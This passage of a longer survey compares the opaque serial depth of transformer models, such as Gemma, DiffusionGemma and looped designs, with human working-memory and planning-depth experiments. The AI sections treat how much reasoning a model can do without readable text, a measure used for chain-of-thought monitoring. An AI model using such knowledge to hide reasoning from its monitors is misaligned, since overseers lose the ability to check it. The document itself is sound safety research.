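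Formally, the depth of a pass is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit rules out a giant table listing the answer to every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the longest path through a circuit they know computes the function, which gives an upper bound. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, and so does applying a simple function to one number. Adding k numbers takes ⌈log₂ k⌉ steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs.

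They illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and then replaces negative results with zero, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them up (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
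- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up, which takes 3 steps.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The formula for the smallest is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, so looking back over more text takes almost no extra depth. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, the context accounts for only 120 of the 4,490 steps, and doubling it would add eight.

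A single addition counts as a step, so these thousands of steps are not thousands of thoughts. The total also depends on the counting rules. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the measure that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, first published in September 2026. In this version, one gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it can combine operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count separately. The bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model falls to 1,954, or about 75 steps for each of its 26 layers. Comparisons between models under the same rules are therefore more informative than any single total.

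Redwood's version mainly contributes a rule for which steps count as readable. Tokens count only if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. Its developers must also not have added outputs without such a meaning, or altered the model so that it treats tokens as a code for some other kind of data. The rule does not depend on whether people can actually follow the resulting chain of thought, so developers can work out the depth before training a model, but a model with a garbled chain of thought can still have a low depth score.

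Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly across open-weight models, and that none of those that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so a model with 16 times as many would be about twice as deep. They project that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Developers have mostly added serial steps by having models write more.

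Two recent models are deeper than their number of layers would suggest. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 steps come from repeatedly rescaling groups of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the measure, because a calculation that small could not support much reasoning. They take Kimi-K3's depth more seriously, because part of its attention uses an unreadable state that the model updates from token to token.

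### When an intermediate step counts as readable

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows that the limit on unwritten reasoning can depend heavily on which steps count as readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token at a time. It carries the current tokens from each revision to the next, along with a vector for each position that blends the candidate tokens, weighted by their probability.

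Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the depth both ways. If the vectors are unreadable, the longest opaque chain runs through all 48 revisions and has up to 608,016 steps. This is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. If the vectors are readable, the count restarts at each revision and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 model's. The 608,016 figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would shorten the chain to about a third of that length.

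To find out which count is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues limited the information in the vectors. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability of at least 3%, did not reduce the model's scores on their benchmarks. The tokens above the 3% threshold were mostly candidates for the final token in that position or a nearby one, or tokens with a similar meaning. Many of the top eight made no sense, probably because the first often had nearly all the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

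Redwood Research still classifies DiffusionGemma as having high opaque depth, because training never tied the vectors to text that people can understand. Redwood considers this kind of analysis worthwhile, but expects it to work less well on larger models.

Both counts describe the same calculation. The lower one is reasonable for monitoring if the vectors really are readable. The higher one seems more relevant to internal search, because it reflects how many serial steps the model can take before it finalizes its text. The readability tests suggest that researchers could see some of the intermediate results, but, as Engels and colleagues note, seeing them doesn't explain how the model got from one to the next.

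### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer gains depth without storing more layers. Raschka's explainer on the design describes one example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which has 22 layers. The model turns the text into vectors and passes them through all 22 layers as usual. It then passes the resulting vectors through the same 22 layers again before choosing the next token. The vectors go through 44 layers of processing, although the model stores weights for only 22. This saves storage, but the model still does about as much computation as an ordinary 44-layer model.

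Other designs repeat their layers more. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, equivalent to 192 layers. A research model from 2025 has two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers. Whoever runs it can choose the number of loops, and with 32 loops each token gets the equivalent of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. OpenAI has not confirmed a news report that GPT-6 Astra is looped, though its chief scientist says the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

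Running a transformer's whole stack of layers k times before each token makes its opaque serial depth k times as large. This looping would suit an internal search, because the network could learn once how to evaluate a position and reuse the same weights on every loop. The intermediate results would also stay in the activations.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a looped transformer can track the cups through a list of n rearrangements by repeating its middle layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, which is only ten times when n is 1,000. It uses the same weights for every length. Another such transformer can determine whether one point in a network of n points leads to another. Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do either for every n. To make up for fixed depth, the layers' width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n, or the number of written steps would have to grow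 faster than log n.

They also trained ordinary transformers of different sizes to track permutations of five objects and measured how long a list each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. According to the lines they fitted to the results, going from 6 to 24 layers extended the list from about 23 permutations to about 310. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model from 512 to 1,024 extended it only from about 23 to 30. Each doubling of the list took 4.8 more layers, close to the four in their formula, so the solutions learned in training were almost as efficient as the one in the proof.

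Logarithmic looping also has limits. If another standard conjecture is true, it cannot solve the hardest problems in P, which a transformer can solve by writing out a polynomial number of steps, so it cannot replace a long chain of thought on every problem.

### Trading depth for breadth

A transformer could use Merrill and Sabharwal's method for networks to find its way through the maze of 1,093 places without searching it serially. Suppose every corridor is a one-way link leading away from the entrance. The transformer first records whether a single link joins each pair of places. In round one, it checks whether each pair has a place in between that is one link from both, which finds all routes of up to two links. Round two joins these into routes of up to four links, and round three into routes of up to eight. Three rounds are enough because no route in the maze has more than six links.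 The transformer can then look up which of the three turns at the entrance leads to the prize.

Depth-first search might need 1,093 sequential visits to get the same answer. The parallel method takes 24 layers, including those that set up the problem and read out the result. But it needs enormous breadth, since the proof gives the transformer n³ blank tokens, or about 1.3 billion for this maze. No real model is likely to work this way. Still, the example shows that choosing the correct first turn without written reasoning would not by itself be evidence of serial search.

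Some planning problems seem much harder to solve in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning when actions have uncertain results. Efficient serial algorithms exist for this problem, but under widely believed conjectures, circuits of low depth cannot solve it in general. The researchers suggest that a network of limited depth would therefore struggle to do much planning within one forward pass. As with the cups, however, this claim is about problems of unlimited size, and it does not rule out solving small cases or finding good approximations.

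An upper bound on depth also doesn't show how a model uses its steps. The largest Gemma 3 model could use all 11,662 steps to recall a stored answer. The bound rules out a longer unwritten search only if that search can't be rearranged to run in parallel.

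## Experiments on human memory capacity and chunking

Psychologists have to infer the limit on human working memory from what people get right and wrong, whereas anyone can count a transformer's layers. Inferring the limit is hard because people are good at getting around it. Someone who has to remember a phone number may repeat it under their breath, break it into groups or notice a birthday in it. The estimate fell from seven items to about four largely because experimenters learned to block these strategies.

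### From seven to four

In 1956, George Miller wrote that people can repeat seven items, give or take two, after hearing them once. He was cautious about the number. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* recounts that people can also sort stimuli such as tones into only six or seven categories, and that Miller wondered whether the match was more than a coincidence. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) argued for a limit of four and suggested that Miller's seven had been mostly a rhetorical device.

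Cowan mainly argues that an ordinary memory test measures several things at once. A person might recall eight items by silently repeating five of them and holding only the other three in mind. This silent repetition, called rehearsal, can maintain about two seconds of speech with little attention. To prevent it, experimenters have people say "the, the, the" while a list of words plays. They also use the same few short words in every list, which makes it harder to remember the order through associations in long-term memory. Cowan found nine such studies, which gave 17 estimates of capacity. Sixteen were between three and five items, and the other was 2.4.

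Distraction has a similar effect. Cowan and his colleagues had people play a rhyming game with pictures while ignoring spoken digits in their headphones. Now and then the game stopped just after a list ended, and the players had to type the digits they had heard. Adults got about 3.5 digits right, regardless of list length. When they listened to the digits from the start, they got about 5.4. Individual averages for the ignored lists ranged from about two to almost six, so people vary a lot around the figure of four.

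The best-known visual test is a change-detection task that Steven Luck and Edward Vogel published in 1997. People saw between one and 12 colored squares for a tenth of a second. After a 0.9-second blank, the squares reappeared, sometimes with one in a new color, and people said whether anything had changed. Because they gave only one response, they could not forget some squares while reporting others. They were almost always right with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more. Estimates of individual capacity ranged from 2.2 to 4.7 squares.

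In another version, Luck and Vogel used bars that varied in size, orientation, color and whether they had a gap. People remembered all four features of each bar as well as any single feature. Someone who held four bars in mind was therefore holding 16 features, which suggests that the limit applies to whole objects.

The agreement among these experiments is impressive, but Cowan chose which ones to count. He left out tasks in which people could probably group the items, or in which an item might not have been a single chunk. Few of the original researchers had checked for chunking directly. Cowan argues that the similarity of the results supports his selection, though he admits some don't fit. For example, people recalled only 2.7 Chinese radicals (components of written characters) that had no familiar spoken names, compared with 6.4 characters they could pronounce. He suggests that the radicals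 looked too much alike, but calls this speculative.

Capacity depends on the material even when experimenters don't try to block these strategies. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports that people can hold about eight digits or six words, but only four or five colors and one or two shaded cubes.

### Slots, a shared resource or interference

Luck and Vogel's results seemed to show that working memory has about four slots. In this account, each slot stores one object accurately, and an object without a slot isn't stored at all, so the person has to guess. The drop in accuracy beyond four squares fits this account well, as does the fact that giving the objects more features didn't seem to lower accuracy.

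Another theory treats capacity as a resource, such as a limited amount of neural signal, that the mind divides among all the items. Every item gets a share, but each is remembered less precisely as more are added. To test this, experimenters ask people to reproduce a color or an angle exactly, instead of saying whether something changed. If people had four accurate slots, their errors should be equally small for one to four items. Bays, Schneegans and colleagues (2024), in *Representation and computation in visual working memory*, report that errors grow even between one item and two.

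A third explanation is interference, in which stored items corrupt one another. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors with longer lists, but nearly always by choosing another word from the same list rather than a word that had not been there. Longer lists impaired memory for which word went where, but not memory for the words themselves. This is close to what Frankland and colleagues' theory of reusable codes predicts.

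Bays and colleagues conclude that the original slot theory has failed and that its successors are hardly about slots. In one successor, a single item can fill several slots, and the mind averages their contents. Another lets precision vary continuously and keeps only a limit on how many items can be stored. Its supporters point to answers that look like guesses, as if the item had never been stored. Bays and colleagues reply that resource models already produce such answers, because precision varies by chance and sometimes falls almost to zero, so the limit is unnecessary.

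Paul Bays and Wei Ji Ma, who co-wrote the review, helped develop the resource models, so it is not neutral. But its argument about guesses seems sound, because a model with no maximum number of items can reproduce the same data. The review also allows for interference, since it counts interactions between remembered items as a source of noise. On this reading, memory becomes too unreliable for most tests at roughly four items, and there may not be four separate slots.

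The difference could matter to someone comparing several plans. If working memory had four slots, the planner couldn't hold a fifth plan in mind. If plans shared a resource, the planner would have a vaguer idea of how good each one was and would struggle to choose between two similar ones. If plans interfered with each other, the planner might remember all the plans and prices but attach a price to the wrong plan.

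### Working on one item at a time

People who can hold four items in working memory may still be unable to work on all four at once. In *Serial attention within working memory*, Garavan (1998) asked ten students to keep separate counts of rectangles and triangles that appeared one by one. The students pressed a bar to call up the next shape, so the time between presses showed how long each update took. They took 483 milliseconds longer on average when the shape differed from the previous one and they had to switch counts. This delay ranged from 306 to 696 milliseconds between students and did not fall reliably over two days. Garavan concluded that attention within working memory can hold only one count at a time.

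The students might have been faster on repeats just because they had seen the same shape twice. *The focus of attention in working memory* (Oberauer, 2013) describes an experiment by Klaus Oberauer that involved no shapes or counting. People memorized four digits, each in its own color. They then saw a series of colored operations, such as "+3", and applied each one to the digit of the same color. They were faster when an operation used the same digit as the previous operation. *Selective attention to elements in working memory* (Oberauer, 2003) reports that people were slower when they switched digits, even when they did not have to update them.

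In related experiments, people memorized one set of digits for arithmetic and another only for later recall. The arithmetic took longer when the arithmetic set was larger, but the size of the recall set did not matter once people had about two seconds to put it aside. Oberauer proposed that working memory has three levels: an outer level of easily reached long-term memories, a middle level of about four directly available chunks, and a focus of attention that selects one chunk to work on. Brian McElree also argued that the focus holds only one item, because people can access the item they have just processed faster than the others.

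This focus may be narrow because its purpose is selection. Someone who has to add three to the red digit must select that digit and not the green one. Oberauer therefore thinks the focus can take in more than one item, but that doing so usually defeats its purpose.

Oberauer and Svetlana Bialkova tested whether people fetch two items from memory one after the other or both at once. They used problems such as "red plus green", which require two digits from memory. Suppose that fetching a digit takes 600 milliseconds, or 400 if the last problem used it too. If people fetch the digits one after the other, two new digits take 1,200 milliseconds, one new and one repeated digit take 1,000, and two repeated digits take 800. If people fetch both at once, they wait only for the slower one, so the times are 600, 600 and 400. These figures are invented, but the logic is general. In the experiment, people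 gained time only when both digits were repeated. Oberauer concludes that they fetched the two digits in parallel.

Carrying out two operations at once was harder. In another experiment, people held two digits and the positions of two dots in memory, and each step told them to change one digit and move one dot. They were faster when a step used the same digit or the same dot as the previous one, and these savings usually added up, as expected if people access the digit and the dot serially. They accessed the two in parallel only when they had mentally linked them. Even after 36 sessions, making both changes took longer than making one. In an earlier study with only one digit and one dot, people eventually made both changes without slowing down, so the difficulty may come partly from having to select the right items.

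Practice can also widen the focus of attention. Verhaeghen and colleagues gave five people ten hours of practice on an n-back task, in which they judged whether each item matched the one n places earlier. In the first hour, responses took about 300 milliseconds longer when n was greater than one than when it was one. By the tenth hour, this difference had disappeared, and each increase in n, up to four, added only about 30 milliseconds. The researchers interpret this as a search through a larger focus, so the search might still be serial after practice.

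Other evidence casts doubt on a strict limit of one item. *Three visual working memory representations simultaneously control attention* found that three remembered items could all distract people during the same visual search. Rensink's *Four-sight in Hindsight* found a capacity of four when people had to detect a change, but only one when they had to detect that something had not changed. *Repetition effects in object switch costs* argues against using switch costs to measure the focus of attention at all.

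Oberauer later changed his explanation of these costs. If people retrieve a 3 from the list 2, 5, 3 and then retrieve a 3 from a different list, they are slower than if they need a new digit. We would not expect this if the 3 had stayed in the focus, ready for use. He now thinks that repetition helps mainly because the cue (the color, for example) is still active and its link to the item has grown stronger.

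Delays in switching between items are therefore better evidence about how people process items than about how many fit into the focus of attention. A planner could keep several options in memory while working on one of them. If switching between plans takes as long as switching between Garavan's counts, following one plan for several steps would be faster than alternating between plans.

### Chess positions and chunks

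The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players positions from real games for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. Masters correctly placed nearly every piece, while a weaker player managed about half. A board can have 25 or more pieces, so the masters seemed to far exceed the usual memory limit.

William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test in 1973 with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, and added positions with randomly scrambled pieces. After seeing a real middle-game position for five seconds, the master correctly replaced about 16 pieces, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. With a scrambled position, each replaced only about three or four. The master's advantage on real positions therefore came almost entirely from knowing chess rather than from a better general memory.

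Chase and Simon also timed the players. Pieces that a player put down within about two seconds of each other tended to be related, for example because one defended the other. A longer pause usually came before an unrelated group. This suggests that the master recalled the board as a series of familiar patterns, each taking up one place in working memory.

The exact numbers aren't very reliable because there was only one player at each level, but later studies have also found the difference between real and scrambled boards. Fernand Gobet and Simon later found that masters have a small advantage even on scrambled boards, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Cowan reports that they also found that experts differ from weaker players in the size of their chunks, not the number.

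Some of the chess master's advantage may come from good guesses. Bays and colleagues point out that people who remember a kitchen will usually be right to assume it had a stove, even if they never noticed one. Similarly, a master who remembers that the king has castled can guess where some of the pawns are. Bays and colleagues say it is often impossible to tell how far knowledge helps people store a scene and how far it helps them reconstruct it.

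Experiments with words avoid some of these complications. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a study in which Zhijian Chen and Cowan taught people pairs of words and then blocked rehearsal during the memory test. People recalled about three chunks whether the chunks were single words or pairs, so they remembered about twice as many words when they knew the pairs. In an earlier study that allowed rehearsal and scored order strictly, people did equally well with eight single words and four pairs. The number of words seemed to matter more there than the number of chunks, presumably because people need time to rehearse each word.

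### How much four chunks can hold

A limit of four chunks does not fix the amount of information a person can hold, because a chunk can stand for anything the person has already learned. If someone knows N equally likely patterns, choosing one of them conveys log₂ N bits of information, so four chunks hold

4 × log₂ N bits.

For example, imagine people who have learned every possible number with a certain number of digits and can treat each one as a single chunk:

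| Digits in each chunk | Patterns to learn | Digits in four chunks | Information in four chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 13.3 bits |
| 2 | 100 | 8 | 26.6 bits |
| 3 | 1,000 | 12 | 39.9 bits |
| 4 | 10,000 | 16 | 53.2 bits |

Each row adds 13.3 bits but requires ten times as many patterns. The extra capacity therefore depends on storing more patterns in long-term memory, and the number needed soon becomes very large. The patterns also help only with the material they were made for. Someone who knows all 10,000 four-digit numbers will be no better at remembering letters, and a chess master's patterns are little use on a scrambled board.

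People can build chunks up gradually, and Cowan sees no limit to their eventual size. But he argues that to make a new chunk on the spot, a person has to hold all its parts in mind at once, so it can have only about four parts. This would help explain why people who are new to a problem cannot use chunking to get around the working-memory limit.

### The runner who remembered 79 digits

In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student known as S.F., who began with an ordinary span of about seven digits. He practiced for more than 230 hours over about a year and a half, listening to digits at one per second and repeating them in order, and by the end he could repeat 79.

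S.F. was a keen runner and turned groups of three or four digits into running times. For example, he heard 3492 as 3 minutes and 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile at the time. He turned groups that made no sense as times into ages or dates. When the experimenters gave him digits that he could not turn into running times, his digit span fell almost to its starting level. His span for letters stayed at about six throughout, so practice had not enlarged his working memory in general.

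Four chunks of four digits would have given S.F. only 16 digits. To fit 79 digits into four chunks, he would have needed chunks of about 20 digits, and there are 10²⁰ different numbers of that length. Larger chunks in working memory therefore cannot fully explain his recall. S.F. also arranged his running times into groups, and those groups into larger groups, so he could work through the list from the top, recalling one small group at a time. After a session, he could still remember most of the digits he had heard that day, so he must have stored them in long-term memory.

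Ericsson and Walter Kintsch called this skill long-term working memory in 1995. An expert stores new information in long-term memory but keeps in mind a few cues for retrieving it directly. Carruthers (2014), in *Evolution of Working Memory*, gives the example of a bus conductor who knows which of dozens of passengers have already paid. Interruptions help distinguish the two kinds of memory, because a distraction wipes out what a person is actively holding but has little effect on long-term memory. Neil Charness found in 1976 that chess players who did another task for half a minute before rebuilding a position forgot very little of it.

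The case of S.F. shows that people can learn to use long-term memory for temporary storage. Digits came at one per second, so S.F. had only three or four seconds to store each running time, less than Simon and Newell had allowed for a single symbol, yet he stored about 20 running times in a row. If a planner could store half-explored options this way, a search would no longer be limited to four places in working memory. But S.F. needed hundreds of hours to develop this skill for digits alone, so it is unlikely to help with an unfamiliar problem.

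### A limit that comes from learning

Learning might also explain part of the limit. A brain may have enough neurons to hold more than four items but fail to learn how to manage them. Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025) tested this idea in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints* using a transformer, which can look back at everything in its context and so has no equivalent of an anatomical storage limit.

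Sathe and colleagues trained a model on a symbolic task that required it to keep track of several symbols. Sathe's published code, *wm-computational-limits*, includes a version of Store-Ignore-Recall, a test that researchers also use with people. The team varied the number of symbols the model had to maintain at once and kept the task otherwise equally complex. The model had more difficulty learning the task when it had to maintain more symbols, even though all of them remained available in its context. The team suggests that human limits may have arisen in the same way.

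This idea is promising, but slow learning differs from a fixed capacity of four. A model that struggles with a task early in training might master it later, and large language models score nearly perfectly on many human memory tests. Transformers also learn differently from brains.

*Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, also from Michael Frank's group, describes a more biologically realistic model that simulates the prefrontal cortex, which maintains information, and the basal ganglia, which help manage it. The model started with something like slots but learned to store several items in the same group of neurons. This let it hold more items with less precision, so it ended up behaving as though it were dividing a resource. If the human brain learns in a similar way, the number of items people can hold will depend on what they have practiced as well as on their anatomy.

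### Holding items and using them

Most of these experiments measure how much people can hold in memory for a few seconds. A search also requires replacing old results with new ones and comparing options. Cowan excluded tasks that require constant updating, such as n-back, because the updating itself may use some of people's capacity. He notes that n-back is hard even with only three items to remember. Excluding these tasks was sensible for measuring storage, but the resulting estimate of four items probably overstates the capacity available during a search.

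Working-memory capacity seems to matter for solving problems. Carruthers reports that differences in working memory account for most, if not all, of the variation in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. But the tests behind such correlations often require people to process information as well as store it, and a correlation can't show that people with more capacity use it to search.

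Comparisons with animals also suggest that storage capacity only partly explains why people are so much better than monkeys at solving unfamiliar problems. In one experiment that Carruthers describes, a macaque had to repeat a sequence of positions, and it remembered the first three but was at chance on the fourth. If monkeys can hold nearly as many items as people, capacity alone cannot explain the difference. Carruthers cautions that the monkey may have mentally rehearsed its movements, so its true capacity could be lower.

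Garavan's counting task comes closer to what a search requires. The students had to remember only two numbers, about half the usual limit, yet they got at least one wrong in about 30% of trials. Most mistakes were small, typically a single count off by one, which suggests that the students were trying but sometimes slipped during an update. A person comparing a new plan with the best one so far would similarly have to keep at least two values up to date.

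## Experiments on how far ahead people plan

Garavan's students often made mistakes while keeping just two counts up to date, so it would be surprising if people could plan far ahead. But planning depth, the number of steps a person considers before acting, is harder to measure than memory for digits, because plans cannot be observed directly. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes inferring planning from behavior as an ill-posed problem, since many strategies can lead to the same decision.

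### Inferring depth from choices

Researchers usually build several models that look ahead by different amounts and check which one chooses most like a person. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015) give the example of a player who climbs a triangle of disks, stepping up to the left or right and collecting points from each disk. The first disk is worth 16 points on the left and 64 on the right. The left disk leads to one worth 81, but the right disk leads to nothing better than 16. A player who looks one row ahead goes right and has 80 points after two steps. A player who looks two rows ahead goes left and has 97.

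People are inconsistent, so the models usually predict probabilities. A common formula is

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_left − V_right))),

where V is the best total that the model can see in each direction, and β determines how closely choices follow these totals. If β is 0.1, a model that looks two rows ahead goes left about 85% of the time, while a model that looks one row ahead does so less than 1% of the time. A single step to the left is therefore about 100 times as likely under the deeper model. Researchers combine the probabilities of all of a person's choices and pick the depth that makes the whole record most likely.

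This method's weakness is that its result depends on how the model values the places where its look-ahead stops. Suppose a player who has noticed that small disks often lead to large ones treats the 16 as worth 70. This player goes left after looking only one row ahead, but the formula would estimate a depth of two. So a shallow search with a good evaluation can look like a deep search. Researchers can reduce the problem by using unfamiliar tasks, by designing layouts where different depths lead to different choices, and by comparing their estimates with thinking times or eye movements.

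### Cutting a search short

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to plan sequences of two to eight moves between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and each move won or lost a known amount. There are 256 possible sequences of eight moves. On half the trials, people had to choose the whole sequence before making any move.

One box gave a simple test of whether people looked ahead. Moving out of it in one direction lost 20 but led to a box where the next move could win a large reward. People made this move about 90% of the time when they had at least two moves left. When they had only one left, they could no longer reach the reward and would have won 20 by going the other way, but they still took the loss about 40% of the time. The drop from 90% to 40% is good evidence of search, because only what could happen next had changed.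 The remaining 40% suggests that people had also learned to like a box that usually led to a reward.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people prune, meaning they stop considering a branch once it looks bad. In their model, a person may stop thinking at any step and treat the rest of the sequence as worth nothing, and the chance of stopping can be different after a large loss. Suppose it is 50% after a large loss and 20% otherwise (these figures are invented). A sequence that loses 70 and then wins 140 is really worth 70, but on average it seems worth −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0. A sequence that wins 20 and then loses 20 is worth nothing, but on average it seems worth 20 − 0.8 × 20 = 4, so the person would prefer the worse sequence.

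A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of people's choices. The best model, which included pruning and the learned attraction to certain boxes, predicted 91%. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping the search was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. People pruned just as much in the groups where it cost them money, so Huys and colleagues consider pruning a reflex. People also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as gains, but this did not explain the pruning. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* replicated the main result and found no difference between depressed and healthy people.

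Snider and colleagues, by contrast, found no pruning. Six people, including two of the researchers, climbed triangles of disks that scrolled down a touchscreen at two speeds. They did not seem to simplify the task by chasing the largest disks or avoiding the smallest. Their scores fit a complete search of all paths up to a limited depth, with a trade-off between looking further ahead and making new plans more often. If a player looks d rows ahead and makes a new plan every r steps, a complete search takes an average of

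(d + 1) × 2^d / r

additions per step. With fast disks, people scored about as well as a model that looked two rows ahead at every step (12 additions) or three rows ahead at every third step (about 11). With slow disks, they could look five rows ahead only if they made a new plan every three or four steps. At four steps, that takes 48 additions per step, compared with 192 for a new plan at every step.

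People took roughly a second per step, which is enough time to move only about five symbols into or out of memory at Simon and Newell's estimate of 200 milliseconds per symbol. Snider and colleagues agree that nobody could deliberately do so many additions so quickly, and suggest that people relied on vision, which can process many parts of a scene in parallel. If so, looking five rows ahead would not be evidence of serial search. The depth estimates also varied with the method. One analysis gave averages of 5.0 rows for slow disks and 3.5 for fast ones, but another, which used only the choices that matched a single depth, gave 3.3 and 2.8.

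The two experiments may have produced different results on pruning because their tasks differed. Snider and colleagues point out that their players could see the value of each disk from its size, whereas Huys's volunteers had to learn what the moves were worth. The disks also all had positive values, and players lost points only if they missed one, so the layout contained no large losses like those that led people to prune in Huys's task.

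### Matching the depth to the problem

Psychologists often use a puzzle called the Tower of London to test planning. In the usual version, three colored balls sit on a tall peg that holds three balls, a middle peg that holds two and a short peg that holds one. The person has to turn one arrangement into another in as few moves as possible, moving one ball at a time. Suppose red is on top of green on the tall peg, blue is on the middle peg, and the goal is to swap red and green. Every ball is already on the correct peg, so a rule such as "move each ball to its final peg" doesn't help. The solution is to move red to the short peg and green on top of blue, then return red to the tall peg, followed by green. The first two moves seem to make things worse because they take red and green off the correct peg, so a person who considers only the next move has no reason to make them.

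Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, report that people depart further from the minimum number of moves when a Tower of London problem requires deeper planning. People may look only a few moves ahead, or they may sometimes slip while imagining a move. With a 5% chance of a slip at each move, they would get through two moves without error 90% of the time but five moves only 77% of the time. The puzzle also has just 36 possible arrangements, and *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* argues that such simple tasks reveal little about how people plan when they cannot search everything.

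Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, used harder puzzles. People had 60 seconds to draw a path on their phones that collected every gem in a grid without visiting any point twice. To avoid a dead end, a planner had to consider between one and eight gems at once, depending on the puzzle. For the 65 people who tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles, the researchers compared the number of gems each person collected before first backtracking with the results of eight planners, which looked from one to eight gems ahead. At each level of difficulty, the planner that most often fit best was the one that looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required.

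People therefore seem to adjust how far ahead they plan, up to eight gems ahead in the hardest puzzles. This doesn't contradict a working-memory limit of four chunks, since the grid stayed in view and the line on the screen recorded the route so far. The method may also exaggerate depth. A planner that looks less far ahead than the minimum always gets stuck, so anyone who finishes without backtracking will appear to have planned at least that far ahead. People also preferred points connected to other well-connected points, even when these were not on the shortest route. This preference could help them avoid dead ends without looking far ahead. Eluchans and colleagues say their results do not identify the algorithm people used, though they mention iterative deepening as one possibility.

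Kryven and colleagues studied planning with incomplete information. People walked through a maze on a screen, looking for an exit that was equally likely to be on any hidden tile. They had to decide which room to look into first. In one of the models, the cost of choosing a room is

C = s + p × e + γ(1 − p) × C_next.

Here s is the number of steps needed to see into the room, p is the chance that the exit is there, and e is the average number of further steps to the exit if it is there. C_next is the cost of the best continuation if the exit is elsewhere, and γ is a discount factor, as in the plan-until-habit model.

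For example, imagine a compact room and a long room that are equally likely to contain the exit. Each is five steps from the start, and going from one to the other takes ten. Once the person sees into the room with the exit, the exit is on average one step away if the room is the compact one and four if it is the long one. With γ = 1, the expected number of steps is 12.5 in either order. With γ = 0.5, it is 9 when starting with the compact room and 9.75 when starting with the long one. A maze of this kind appeared twice in the experiment, and 71% and 68% of people chose the compact room first.

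The first experiment had 116 participants and mostly two-room mazes, and the discounting model did only slightly better than the best one-step rule. The second had 100 participants and mazes with four to ten rooms, designed so that one-step rules such as "go to the nearest room" did not favor any option at the first choice. Planning models did much better than those rules there, which is good evidence that people looked beyond the next room.

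The evidence for a short planning horizon in this task is weaker. In the second experiment, the model that best matched people's overall choices distorted the probabilities instead of discounting the future. A low discount factor γ might also reflect impatience rather than a limit on how far ahead people can think. But people whose choices suggested more look-ahead took longer over their first move and less time over later ones, as we would expect if they had planned the later moves in advance.

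Kryven and colleagues also describe experiments that record planning more directly, by making people uncover the values in a tree before they choose a route. In one version, people planned a three-step route through a web with 16 hidden gains and losses. Each click revealed one value and triggered a three-second delay. The ideal planner clicks only when the expected improvement to the route is worth the wait. People's clicks were broadly consistent with this ideal, and they changed their strategy when the pattern of rewards changed. But they tended to inspect places in the order they would visit them, even when another order would have been better. This is strong evidence that people can choose sensibly what to consider next. The experiment does not test whether thought is serial or how memory limits it, because the computer accepted only one click at a time and displayed the tree.

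### Playing a game for the first time

Wentworth's argument for general-purpose search concerns jobs that people do only once, so their first attempts at a task are particularly relevant. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. The games resembled tic-tac-toe but varied in board size, the number of pieces players could place and the way to win. In one experiment, 302 people made 9,892 moves across 40 of these games and tic-tac-toe itself, and no one played the same game twice.

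The researchers compared these moves with three models. One chose moves at random, and another searched about five moves deep. The third scored each possible next move by how much the resulting board advanced the player's own goal and blocked the opponent's. This one-step model best explained people's moves in 37 of the 41 games.

New players therefore seem to imagine moves and evaluate where they lead, which counts as search even under the narrow definition, but they rarely look far. Late in a game, when fewer moves remained, deeper models did about as well as the one-step model. Players rely mainly on evaluation, which they can derive from the rules of each game. This is some evidence of generality, since players can use the same procedure to pursue a new goal when the rules change. However, the games all belonged to a familiar family, and the one-step model did less well in some unusual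 games that change the goal most, including ones where making a line loses.

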